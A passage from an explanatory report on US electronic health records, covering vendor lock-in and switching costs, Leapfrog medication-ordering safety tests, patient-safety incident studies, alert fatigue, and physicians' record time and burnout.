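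The most specific requests came on 21 January 2015, when the AMA and more than 30 other medical societies wrote to DeSalvo. Docnotes' *AMA's letter to ONC* (2015) lists all seven. The societies wanted ONC to separate certification from the meaningful-use programme, reconsider its testing methods, publish vendors' user-testing results in a uniform way, and test how software handles exceptions. They also asked for better guidance and tests for the standard care summary, more consultation, and more education about installation. They wrote that vendors and physicians who specialised in computing had told them that passing certification now took priority over patient safety and physicians' needs in software design.

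Regulators had already relaxed the requirements somewhat, letting physicians meet them during 2014 with the old certified version of their software, the new one or a mixture. The AMA thought this insufficient and noted in *Physicians outline improvements to EHR certification process* that only about 3% of eligible providers had attested to Stage 2 that year. Docnotes replied to the first of the seven points that certification was arguably already separating from the incentive programme. In June the AMA was still asking for better testing of the care summary, a draft standard that it said had made exchange worse by being compulsory (AMA (2015)).

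The concessions changed when physicians had to comply and with which version. They did not oblige any vendor to redesign a screen.

### Why the complaints had so little effect

One explanation is that the people who complained had not bought the software and could not cancel the contract. KLAS Research's *Partnership Vital in EHR Decisions* gives some support to this. It finds that vendors who listen to customers and make the changes they ask for tend to gain market share. Vendors apparently do respond to complaints when they come from the customer. This would also explain how Epic can lead satisfaction rankings while studies of its larger installations keep finding unhappy clinicians.

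A second explanation is the deadlines. Vendors' programmers could not work on usability while they were working on the next stage's objectives, and the letter of January 2015 included this complaint. But the deadlines cannot be the full explanation, because regulators delayed Stage 2 to 2014 and then allowed older software, and no general improvement in usability followed.

The order of events probably matters more. RAND's interviews took place in 2013, the AMA's priorities appeared in late 2014, and the societies' joint letter came in the year the penalties began. By then more than four in five hospitals had electronic records. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. Most physicians no longer wanted to go back to paper, so they could not plausibly threaten to, as the staff at Cedars-Sinai had done in 2003.

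These causes worked together, and the evidence cannot show how much each contributed. ONC could have got around all of them through certification, by requiring every vendor to meet a usability standard in its next certified version. Hospitals would then have received the improvement as an upgrade, without having to change vendors. Congress legislated on record software again in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, chiefly to stop companies from obstructing data exchange.

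### When leaving pays

A hospital that dislikes its software has to compare the benefit of better software with the price of moving. It gains by switching only if

yearly gain × remaining years > migration cost + transition losses.

The remaining years are the years until it would have to replace the old system anyway. Migration cost is what it pays to move, and transition losses are the revenue and work it loses while its staff learn the new system.

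The numbers below are invented for illustration. They describe a hospital group that could move to better software. The first calculation includes only what appears in the group's accounts, and the second adds the unpaid evening hours that its clinicians would save.

| Illustrative figures, $ million | Hospital's accounts only | Including clinicians' unpaid time |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain | 20 | 35 |
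| Remaining years | 10 | 10 |
| Total gain | 200 | 350 |
| Migration cost | 250 | 250 |
| Transition losses | 50 | 50 |
| Total cost | 300 | 300 |
| Switch? | No | Yes |

The hospital's board bases its decision on the middle column, so it stays with its vendor. Its clinicians bear costs that would justify leaving, but those costs aren't in anyone's budget. The table overstates the gain from leaving, because future savings are worth less than money spent now. At a discount rate of 5%, the $200 million gain shrinks to about $154 million.

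Small defects are much less likely to justify switching vendors. Suppose that one confusing ordering screen costs the group $2 million a year in wasted time and corrected mistakes, or $20 million over ten years. No board will spend $300 million to get rid of it, so the vendor can leave the screen alone without losing the customer. Hundreds of such screens might together justify a migration, but the new vendor's screens would have defects that the hospital has not yet discovered.

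Real projects are often bigger. Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group now called Mass General Brigham, budgeted $600 million for its move to Epic and spent $1.2 billion once it counted consultants, training, extra staff and lost revenue. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite this to show how expensive it is to leave Epic, but the reports they rely on describe Partners installing it. The figures are still a useful guide to scale, because a hospital leaving Epic would face the same kinds of cost with its new vendor. If costs in the example above doubled as they did at Partners, the total would be $600 million, and the group should stay with its current vendor even if the calculation includes its clinicians' evenings.

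Hospitals switch vendors more often than the word "lock-in" suggests. In slides from June 2026, Dix and colleagues calculate that about 8% of hospitals change vendors each year, and that 43% did so at least once between 2005 and 2017. Among hospitals that switched once, 69% moved to the vendor most common in their own hospital group, and 13% moved away from it. Similarly, 39% moved to the most common vendor in their local market, and 9% moved away from it. These counts don't show why hospitals switched, but they fit the formula, because joining the group's or region's system can bring a large yearly gain, while replacing one disliked product with another usually does not.

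Some customers say they are stuck. In KLAS's 2025 data, 30% of the Oracle Health customers sampled did not see the product in their long-term plans. Another 35% said either that they might leave or that "they want to leave but can't", according to Fierce Healthcare. KLAS combines those two answers, so the share who feel trapped could be much smaller than 35%.

### The case that Epic earned its position

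The best evidence that Epic won on merit is that Kaiser chose it six years before the subsidies, before it had much of its present network to offer. Since then, the largest buyers, who can afford proper evaluations and have the most to lose, have kept choosing it. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic gains more ground in hospital EHR market share* quotes KLAS's finding that for a decade Epic was the only vendor large health systems picked when they made a new decision. Epic trains its customers intensively and has a reputation for finishing what it starts, and KLAS regularly ranks it near the top for customer experience. Some of its gains also reflect its rivals' troubles. KLAS links declining satisfaction among Oracle Health's customers to repeated layoffs and restructuring since Oracle bought Cerner in 2022.

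Integration has clinical value too. Hospitals that use one vendor throughout are more likely to use their data to monitor patient safety and evaluate care, according to *Single-Vendor Electronic Health Record Use Is Associated With Greater Opportunities*. This association may exist only because better-run hospitals are more inclined to buy a single system. In *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, the odds of reporting ideal exchange of medication information were 1.6 times as high for Epic users as for users of another vendor, athenahealth. The vendor made no difference for notes from independent practices.

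These merits are hard to separate from Epic's size. A hospital that picks Epic to exchange records with its neighbours is making a good decision, but it also gives the next hospital more reason to pick Epic. Epic's larger installations in Europe have gone less smoothly, which suggests that American conditions account for some of its success. Brunner and colleagues found that hospitals that moved to a single vendor also gave up some local control.

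Dix and colleagues modelled how hospitals weigh quality, distance, ownership and ease of data exchange when choosing where to transfer patients. They estimate that putting every hospital on Epic would raise the combined benefit to patients and the hospitals sending them by about 13%. Perfect data exchange between all vendors would raise it by about 21%, though it may not be technically feasible. The model leaves out how a monopoly might affect prices and innovation. Dix and colleagues suggest that an enforced minimum standard for exchange could secure some of the gain without concentrating the market further.

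## What electronic records did to patient safety

Most early studies covered one hospital each, so they could not show how ordering software performed across the country. Better evidence began to accumulate in 2009, when the Leapfrog Group, an employers' safety organisation, started testing the software through its annual hospital survey. Unlike federal certification, the test examines the software as each hospital has set it up. Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024.

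### One dangerous order

For the test, a hospital downloads profiles of 9 to 13 invented patients, with ages, weights, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them in its own record system. A clinician who regularly orders drugs there then enters a set of test orders and notes every warning that appears. Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) lists eight practice orders with the correct responses. One is for 1,000 milligrams of the epilepsy drug phenytoin by mouth every day, roughly three times a usual adult dose. The hospital passes only if the software refuses the dose or warns that it is excessive.

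Another practice order combines two common laxatives. The software should give no warning for this order, because trivial warnings lead doctors to ignore serious ones. The scored test also includes harmless orders as a control, so a hospital cannot pass by claiming that its software warns about every order.

Almost all the dangerous test orders come from real cases in which a drug injured or killed a patient, according to *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020). The score is the percentage of test orders that produced the right response. It measures whether a warning appeared, not whether a doctor in a hurry would have read it.

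### What the software caught

Classen and colleagues analysed 8,657 yearly results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. After nearly a decade of subsidies and upgrades, about one in three dangerous orders still went through without a warning.

The software did much better on simple checks. For checks that need little more than the order and a list of allergies or other drugs, the average rose from 69.8% to 85.6%. For checks that depend on the patient's age, diagnosis or laboratory results, it rose from 29.6% to 46.1%. By 2018 hospitals caught 98.4% of orders for drugs to which the patient was allergic, but only 33.2% of orders for drugs that the patient's diagnosis ruled out, such as certain beta-blockers for someone with asthma.

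The sample grew from 157 hospitals to 1,812, all of them volunteers. Classen and colleagues think volunteers care more about safety than other hospitals do, which would make scores nationally worse than these. But hospitals that repeat the test tend to score higher than first-timers, so the many new participants may have hidden some of the progress at individual hospitals.

An earlier study found that each additional five points on a hospital's score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions, a relative reduction of 43%. If that relationship held for the rise in scores between 2009 and 2018, almost three quarters of such injuries would have disappeared, yet Classen and colleagues cite reports that medication safety problems remain unacceptably common. Hospitals with high scores are probably careful in other ways too.

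More recent scores average about 75%. The share of hospitals that meet Leapfrog's standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). To meet the standard, clinicians must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer, and the software must warn about at least 60% of common serious errors, according to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2024). A hospital can therefore pass while its software misses four in ten of these errors, so the 90% is not the share of errors caught. The improvement is probably real, since Leapfrog has not made the test easier. It has dropped the allergy check, which almost every hospital passed, and the threshold for warnings used to be 50%, as Health Data Management's *CPOE use nearly universal, but hospitals at risk for drug errors*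 reports.

### The same product at different hospitals

In Classen and colleagues' study, vendor choice explained 9.9% of the variation in scores. Customers of the largest vendor had the highest average, 67.4%, and customers of the second largest had one of the lowest, 54.5%. But at least one hospital using each of the nine leading systems had a perfect score.

Most hospitals buy their drug warnings as a separate database that plugs into the record software, and then decide which warnings clinicians will see. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* tested one such database, Medi-Span, with every warning switched on, and compared the results with those of hospitals that had installed it. The table gives the percentage of test orders handled correctly.

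| Type of check | All warnings on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100 | 96.6 |
| Wrong route, such as injecting an oral drug | 50 | 95.3 |
| Single dose too high | 100 | 80.6 |
| Drug interaction | 100 | 78.0 |
| Ruled out by diagnosis | 100 | 36.1 |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100 | 22 |
| Overall | 94 | 65.7 |

Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and the result favors the product because it implies that customers are at fault. The 94% is also an unrealistic target, because no hospital could tolerate every possible warning. Some of the gap comes from missing data. For example, the database can warn that a drug would harm a fetus only if the record correctly lists the patient as pregnant, and many hospitals struggle to keep that entry current.

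Even so, *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* gives good evidence that local decisions matter more than the brand of record software, which explained about 0.1% of the variation among hospitals using this database. It also cites 2024 results from two hospital groups that each used one record vendor and one drug database throughout. Scores ranged from 69% to 93% among the 17 hospitals in one group and from 26% to 89% among the 16 in the other, so a patient's protection depended on which of the group's hospitals admitted them.

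### Deaths, and the trouble with the first year

A drug-ordering test can't show whether patients live longer. The largest study of that question, *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018), compared hospitals' electronic functions between 2008 and 2013 with their patients' deaths within 30 days. It covered patients aged 65 and over with any of 15 common conditions at 3,249 hospitals, according to UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018).

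Each electronic record function that a hospital had at the start of the study was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. As those functions matured, the rate fell by 0.09 points per function per year. Each function that a hospital added during the study was associated with a drop of 0.21 points per year.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Study* (2018), the average hospital began with 5.7 functions and 13.46 deaths per 100 admissions. Those functions would initially add 5.7 × 0.11, or about 0.6, deaths per 100 admissions. Maturation would then remove about 0.5 a year, offsetting the initial increase after roughly 15 months. In Lin and colleagues' predictions of yearly changes in mortality, average adopters did better than non-adopters by 0.67 deaths per 100 admissions.

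But the 0.11 points that Lin and colleagues found are a difference between hospitals that had more functions in 2008 and hospitals that had fewer, not a rise in deaths after installation. Some of the hospitals with more functions had probably used them for years. Functions that hospitals added later were associated with lower mortality, although an average over several years could hide higher mortality in the first few months. An early rise in deaths is a reasonable interpretation, and Pittsburgh's experience fits it, but this study doesn't establish it.

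The gains came mainly from small and non-teaching hospitals, and large or teaching hospitals saw no significant benefit. The researchers suggested to UCSF that a new record system, as a highly visible project in a small hospital, may have prompted other work on quality. If so, the software accounts for only part of the gains. Adler-Milstein's comment that "our study shows they are improving care" is stronger than an observational study can support.

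A review of many such studies, *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, estimates that electronic records reduce the odds of death by about 5% (95% confidence interval 3% to 7%). Its statistical method assumes that every study measures the same effect, but the results varied too much for that, so the interval is too narrow. A modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

A bad first year is therefore weak evidence that a hospital's system will keep doing harm. But if the hospital just waits for improvement, that year's patients are exposed to errors while staff get used to the screens and settings that cause them. It makes more sense to use early results to find and fix faults while everyone still expects changes, and to wait until the second or third year to judge the product.

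### Counting harm from incident reports

Unlike death rates, incident reports, which staff file when something goes wrong, can sometimes show which part of the software hurt someone. Howe, Adams and colleagues (2018) searched reports from 2013 to 2016 for *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm*. According to AJMC's *EHR Usability Linked to Possible Patient Harms, Study Finds*, 1,956 of the 1.735 million reports from 571 Pennsylvania facilities and one large hospital group nearby named a record vendor or product and described possible harm. Of these, 557 (0.03% of all reports) contained language suggesting that poor usability had contributed.

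In 84% of the 557 cases, the patient may have needed extra monitoring, and in 14% the harm may have been temporary. About 1% involved possible permanent harm, and two cases could have required life-saving treatment or ended in death. The most common problems were data entry (27%) and alerts (22%), according to HealthExec's *Issues in EHR usability contribute to patient harm*. MedStar Health's *MedStar Research Team Links Electronic Health Record (EHR) Usability Issues* (2018) describes a physician who ordered a blood thinner to start on 1 October. The software defaulted to 2 October, and the physician noticed only after the order went through.

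The 0.03% figure is a minimum. The search counted only reports that named one of the five largest vendors or its product, which staff rarely do when describing an incident. It would have missed a nurse's report that "the computer" had hidden a dose. Staff also report only a fraction of what goes wrong, and Raj Ratwani, the senior researcher, told AJMC that the true number of safety events could be five or ten times as high. Some vendors' contracts also restricted what clinicians could disclose about faults.

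The share depends heavily on which reports researchers examine. *Exploring the Use of Persuasive System Design Principles* cites an analysis of 9,000 paediatric safety reports in which usability contributed to more than a third of the medication errors. Those reports already concerned drugs and record software, so a high share is unsurprising. Neither percentage is a rate of harm per patient. Reports can also be wrong about the cause, and Howe and colleagues warn that staff may tend to blame the software.

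Asking clinicians directly avoids some of these problems. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues, 2026) analyses incidents that Swiss physicians described in a December 2024 survey. Of the 1,933 physicians who completed it, 398 had experienced an incident in the previous four weeks that they thought endangered a patient. Half of these incidents never reached a formal reporting system or the IT department, and 17.6% of the physicians had told nobody. Physicians in their first year with a system were more likely to describe an incident. Only 9.5% of those invited took part, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer, so the true frequency is probably lower. The survey still helps estimate how many of the incidents physicians notice go unreported.

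### How warnings stop working

Alert fatigue begins with warnings about reasonable orders. Doctors correctly dismiss these warnings many times a day until dismissal becomes a habit, and then they also dismiss the warnings that matter, which look like all the others. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this sequence. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* presents it as a shift from deliberate to habitual thinking and cites a British study, based partly on nurses' own accounts, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than 10.

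The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician explained that an alert about a patient's resuscitation status appeared when the clinician opened the chart to do something else.

Clinicians override most warnings about drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes an academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of those alerts clinically insignificant, and the hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

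These figures also show why an override rate is hard to interpret. Of that hospital's 48 alerts, about 44 were insignificant and 4 mattered. A doctor who overrode only the insignificant alerts would have an override rate of 92%, but so would one who dismissed 44 alerts at random and missed most of the important ones. A doctor who clicked through everything would have a rate of 100%. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care. To measure the harm, a hospital has to examine the alerts that mattered and find out what happened to the patients.

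Alert fatigue also complicates the Leapfrog results. A hospital can raise its score by switching on more warnings, but each extra warning may weaken the others. Software can avoid this trade-off by not offering the dangerous choice. The cancer drug vincristine is meant to be injected into a vein and is usually fatal if injected into the fluid around the spine. Some hospitals let doctors order it only by vein, so no warning is necessary. Such limits may also explain why hospitals clearly outperformed the drug database on wrong routes. The other remedies, such as ranking alerts by severity or suppressing those a doctor always ignores, have worked at single sites, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*.

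### Which faults lasted

Screen design faults have been the most persistent problem. In 2005, Koppel and colleagues described confusion between patients and scattered information in a Pennsylvania system. Nearly 20 years later, wrong-patient errors made up about one in six of the incidents that Swiss physicians described. One physician prescribed for the wrong patient because windows did not close automatically. Another ordered an overdose because the screen showed only drugs from 7 a.m. onward and the previous prescription was at 6:50. The Swiss physicians used different products, so a known type of fault had recurred in newer software.

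Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2025) report the survey's ratings in *EMR usability and patient safety* and conclude that usability and safety have not improved substantially in 15 years. One survey cannot establish a trend, but this one's scores averaged 52% of the maximum and resemble those of earlier studies.

Awkward screens are only weakly associated with lower Leapfrog scores. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) compared the test results of 112 hospitals with 5,689 physicians' ratings of their software. A rating one point higher on a five-point scale was associated with a safety score only 1.1 percentage points higher. The test checks for missing warnings but does not measure wrong-patient errors, so it would miss much of the harm that bad screens cause.

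Hospitals made more progress on faults in local configuration, particularly where someone measured them. Allergy warnings became nearly universal. Holmgren and Bates (2021) found in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* that hospitals given negative public feedback on the test improved by 8.44 percentage points more over the following year than comparison hospitals. Checks against age and diagnosis gained more points than the allergy check, but they started so low that each still caught only a third of dangerous orders in 2018.

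Hospitals' own alerts also malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a new inpatient's home medicines. The reminder fired when physicians started the process before the pharmacists had finished their part. A hospital can repair such a rule without its vendor if someone notices the error.

Configuration affects usability too. Schwappach and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in physicians' usability ratings to differences between hospitals using the same product, 38% to the product and 11% to the individual physician. The estimate comes from seven products at 18 hospitals, and the plausible range for the product's share is 13% to 72%. As in the Leapfrog results, the hospital has a large role, but the vendor's estimated share is much larger here.

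Some faults are in the software itself, and a hospital can only report them and wait. When a Swiss physician stopped a steroid and prescribed a new dose for the next day, the software changed the start to "immediately", leaving the patient scheduled for a double dose. Crashes, outages and slow performance accounted for 15.8% of the incidents. Vendors can act quickly when a test exposes a specific gap. After Medi-Span caught only half of the wrong-route orders in a test, its maker began adding the missing checks. This meant adding rules to a database and did not require clinicians to relearn a screen.

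## What electronic records did to physicians' time and burnout

Physicians told RAND in 2013 that faulty screens and settings also burden the people who work with them. Researchers have since measured how much time physicians spend on electronic records and how many have symptoms of burnout, meaning exhaustion with work and detachment from it. It is much harder to establish how much of that time or burnout the software causes.

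### Hours in the record

Christine Sinsky of the AMA and other researchers observed 57 physicians in four specialties for 430 hours for *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016). The physicians spent 49.2% of the office day on the record and desk work combined, and 27.0% face to face with patients. Even in the examination room, they spent 37.0% of their time on the record and desk work. The 21 who kept diaries reported another one to two hours of work each night, mostly on the record. The practices were self-selected and high-performing. A study of 142 family physicians in Wisconsin, which combined observation with software logs, found nearly six hours of record work in an 11.4-hour day, according to a summary by AONL (2017), the nurse leaders' association.

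Recent studies rely on software logs because observers can follow only a few dozen people. Epic's logs stop counting after five seconds without typing or mouse movement, so they miss some of the time physicians spend reading long notes. Even so, *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) found that 200,081 physicians averaged 5.8 hours in the record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments between November 2021 and April 2022. Notes took 2.3 of those hours, reading charts 1.1, and orders and the inbox 0.8 each. About 3.4 of the 5.8 hours fell within clinic hours, and the rest fell in the early morning, in the evening or on days without appointments. Primary care physicians averaged 7.3 hours in total and orthopaedic surgeons 3.3.

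A newer study, *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity*, covers 218,610 physicians and reports 199 minutes of record use per day with appointments, or 24.5 minutes per visit. The daily figure is lower probably because it is not scaled to eight hours of appointments. One in five physicians spent 11 minutes or less per visit, and another one in five spent 32 minutes or more. Primary care again takes more time, with a median of 36.2 minutes per visit in the two networks that *System-Level Factors and Time Spent on Electronic Health Records* examined.

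Estimates of after-hours work depend on how studies define it. *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours* used paediatricians' actual schedules and found that 15% of their time in the record was after hours. The earlier studies it cites used fixed clock times and found between 12% and 30%. Holmgren and colleagues, who also counted days without appointments, found 42%. A hospital needs to use the same definition every year to tell whether after-hours work is falling.

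None of these figures shows how much work the software added, because physicians also wrote notes and filled in forms on paper. *The impact of eHealth use on general practice workload* reviews studies of electronic records in general practice. Of the effects those studies reported, 62% were increases in workload, 26% were reductions and 11% were neutral. These percentages don't measure the size of the effects.

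Some British hospitals still use paper, which allows a more direct comparison. *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)* followed resident doctors for four hours each and timed the work that neither involved a patient nor needed a doctor. This work took 44.1% of the time where records were electronic and 37.3% where they were on paper, a difference of about 16 minutes per session, though the hospitals may have differed in other ways. The study found no significant difference between Epic and Cerner, but with 18 doctors on one and 11 on the other, it could have detected only a large difference.

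### A score of 45.9

The System Usability Scale (SUS) scores a product from 0 to 100 based on how far users agree with ten statements about it. The average score across studies of many kinds of product is 68. In *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout*, Melnick, Dyrbye and colleagues (2019) used the scale to survey US physicians about their electronic health records between October 2017 and March 2018. They invited 30,456 physicians to a larger survey, and 5,197 responded. A random 1,250 of these received the usability questions, and 870 completed them.

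Physicians gave their record software a mean usability score of 45.9, in the bottom 9% of scores from more than 1,300 earlier studies. Microsoft Excel scores 57 on the same scale and a microwave oven 87. About 84% of the physicians rated their software below the average of 68. The low response rate could have overrepresented unhappy physicians, but Melnick and colleagues also surveyed physicians who had ignored the original invitation and found a similar rate of burnout.

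The physicians also completed the Maslach Burnout Inventory, the standard burnout questionnaire, and 45.9% had at least one symptom of burnout (the same figure as the usability score, by coincidence). The odds of burnout are the number of physicians with it divided by the number without it. Each extra point of usability was associated with 3% lower odds of burnout (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 0.98), after adjustment for age, sex, specialty, practice setting, working hours and nights on call.

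If each point lowers the odds of burnout by 3%, ten points multiply the odds by 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, which would lower the burnout rate from 46% to about 38%. Software with an average score of 68 would correspond to a rate of about 30%. These rough calculations describe the effect of better software only if the whole association is causal.

Usability nevertheless explained only 5.8% of the variation in burnout scores. Better software could still help physicians on average across a large group, even though most of the differences between individual physicians come from other things.

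### What one survey cannot settle

Melnick and colleagues asked about usability and burnout at the same time, so their survey cannot show which came first. Bad software may exhaust physicians, exhausted physicians may rate everything about their work more harshly, or an understaffed clinic may produce both tired physicians and badly configured software. Some respondents may also have blamed the software for rules it merely enforces. Melnick and colleagues give the example of a hospital that makes physicians re-enter a password for every electronic prescription while the hospital next door does not.

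Emergency physicians and neurologists have a higher risk of burnout than radiologists, but they rated their software more favourably. This is weak evidence against the idea that burnout causes the low ratings, because it only compares specialties. An exhausted emergency physician could still rate her software lower than a rested colleague in the same department would.

Melnick, Harry and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load*, used 848 of the same responses to test whether poor usability makes the day's work more demanding, which in turn leads to burnout. They measured demand with four NASA scales, for mental, physical and time demands and for effort, which together run from 0 to 400. Physicians scored 262.5 on average.

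Each extra point of usability was associated with 0.57 points less task load, and higher task load was associated with higher odds of burnout. But usability remained associated with burnout after adjusting for task load (odds ratio 0.978 per point). On the log-odds scale, the path through task load accounts for a little under a fifth of the association between usability and burnout. Usability explained only about 3% of the variation in task load, so other factors mostly determine how demanding a physician's day is. The mediation analysis assumes a causal order that it cannot test, because all the answers come from one survey.

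To settle whether electronic records cause burnout, researchers would need to survey the same physicians before and after their software changed, ideally at hospitals that changed on different dates. The studies that have followed physicians over time mostly track hours. Physicians Practice (2025) describes the one closest to an experiment, in which a large network of clinics in the western United States reserved one appointment slot per half-day for messages, prescription refills and insurers' authorisation forms. Evening and weekend record work dropped quickly, and productivity dipped modestly for a short time. The clinics changed only the schedule, so some of the evening work came from how managers had filled the day.

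### The same software in other countries

Many people in health care blame American billing for the burden and think the software only passes it on. Health Justice Monitor's *The Financialization of US Health Care Is Responsible for the EHR Burden* takes this position, citing a comparison that A. Jay Holmgren and other researchers published in 2021. They used Epic's logs from January to August 2019 to compare clinicians at 348 US health systems with clinicians at 23 in Canada, Europe, the Middle East and Oceania, so everyone in the study used the same vendor's software.

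| Minutes per clinician per day | United States | Elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 40.7 | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Orders | 19.5 | 8.75 | 10.75 |
| Messages | 12.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Reading charts | 17.6 | 14.8 | 2.8 |
| All record use | 90.2 | 59.1 | 31.1 |

The median US clinician spent as long in the electronic record as a clinician at the 99th percentile elsewhere. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for organisation type, size and number of patients. US clinicians received 33.8 messages a day, compared with 12.8 elsewhere. Templates, copying and other automated methods produced 77.5% of the text in their notes, compared with 60.8% elsewhere. This is consistent with physicians filling notes to satisfy Medicare's counting rules.

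The comparison shows that Epic's software does not by itself produce the American workload, but it does not show that billing is the cause. Notes are the part of the record most closely tied to billing, and they account for less than a third of the gap. The countries also differ in staffing, malpractice law and what patients expect from a web portal. The software also varies because each organisation configures its own, and the 23 foreign health systems are a small and probably unusual group.

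The Veterans Health Administration provides a partial check on whether billing is the main reason physicians look at a screen during visits. Congress funds it largely through a budget, so its clinicians depend much less on billing for each visit. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* observed 23 of them in 211 visits and found that the record took 35% of the time in face-to-face visits. Sinsky's team had found 37% for the record and desk work together in ordinary practices. The Veterans study is small and the specialties differ, but the similar results count against billing as the main reason.

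### After the counting rules ended

In January 2021 the billing rules for office visits changed. Physicians no longer had to count body systems and could justify a bill by the complexity of their decisions or the total time they spent on the patient that day. If the old rules had been the main reason for long notes, time spent on notes should have fallen.

*More Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2024) followed 141 primary care physicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system from May 2019 to March 2023. The physicians spent 124.6 minutes on notes per eight hours of appointments in the year before the pandemic, 129.0 minutes in the first full year after the rule change and 127.5 in the year after that. The study covered one health system, had no comparison group and overlapped with the pandemic, so time on notes might have risen even more under the old rules. *Differences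 in physician electronic health record use by telemedicine intensity* found that time on notes also rose at two academic centres after the pandemic began, by 15% and 22%.

Templates and habits may have outlasted the rule that produced them. *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home* (Berg, 2025) reports that Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, has tackled overlong notes by teaching its physicians that they can bill by time. A physician who does not know or trust this has no reason to delete a template that has always satisfied the billing department. Insurers, lawyers and quality programmes may also still want the detail.

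Time on orders and the inbox grew while time on notes stayed level. Arndt and colleagues found that total record time rose from 363 to 391 minutes per eight hours of appointments. Time on orders rose by 59%, from 39 to 62 minutes, and inbox time by 24%, from 57 to 71. Together these increases exceed the increase in total time because time on unlisted activities fell by about 19 minutes, so some of the growth in orders could reflect a change in how the software classified the work.

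The growth in inbox time has a clearer cause: patients' requests for medical advice rose from 9.8 to 15.3 per eight hours of appointments. Arndt and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that each extra patient message adds 2.32 minutes of record time a day. At that rate, the additional requests would add about 13 minutes, close to the 14-minute increase in inbox time.

When physicians cut their visits, their time in the electronic record falls by a smaller proportion. *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns* (2026) compared 772 primary care physicians who had reduced their visits with more than 16,000 who had not. A year later, the first group's visits had fallen by 32.6% relative to the others, but their time in the record had fallen by only 21.2%. Their remaining patients were also more complex, which explains some of the difference.

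However, message volume and billing rules are not fully separate from the software. The record's portal made it easy for patients to send messages, and its templates made it easy to produce long notes. With the same rules and patients, a paper system would have generated fewer messages and shorter notes, because telephoning a clinic and writing by hand take more effort.

### Burnout rose and fell while the software stayed

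Shanafelt, West and colleagues (2025) extended the longest national series of burnout surveys to 2023 in *Changes in Burnout and Satisfaction With Work-Life Integration in Physicians*. AMA's *National physician burnout survey* reports that 45.5% of physicians had at least one symptom of burnout in 2011, 54.4% in 2014, 43.9% in 2017, 38.2% in 2020, 62.8% in 2021 and 45.2% in 2023.

The rise in burnout up to 2014 coincided with the rush to install electronic records, which fits the complaints of those years. But burnout then fell to its lowest recorded level in 2020, when nearly every hospital had the software. Physicians may have become used to it, or the fall may have been unrelated. Burnout jumped in 2021, during the pandemic, but by 2023 it had returned to its 2011 level, even though Wisconsin physicians were spending more time on records.

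The latest figure comes from a separate AMA survey, with nearly 19,000 responses from 106 organisations that chose to take part. *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%* (Berg, 2026) reports a burnout rate of 41.9% for 2025, down from 43.2% in 2024 and 48.2% in 2023. The AMA's figure for 2022 was 53%. Because the organisations volunteer, and many have programmes to improve well-being, their physicians may be better off than most. The two surveys should not be joined into one series, since they differ by three points for 2023, the year they share.

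Between 2023 and 2024, physician burnout fell by five percentage points, but the share of physicians who spent more than eight hours a week on record work outside normal hours rose from 20.9% to 22.5%. In 2025, physicians still named ineffective record systems among their main sources of stress, along with poor leadership, understaffing and administrative work.

Comparing specialties also shows that long hours in the record can go with low burnout. Medical Economics (2026) reports burnout of 23.3% among infectious disease specialists and 29.3% among kidney specialists in the 2025 survey, against nearly 50% in emergency medicine. Yet in the 2021–22 logs, infectious disease specialists spent more time in the record than any other specialty, 8.4 hours per eight hours of appointments, and kidney specialists were third at 7.5. Perhaps their burnout is low because reading complicated charts is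 part of the work these physicians chose. These are averages for whole specialties in different samples and years, so within a specialty the heaviest users may still be the most burnt out.

### How much each cause can carry

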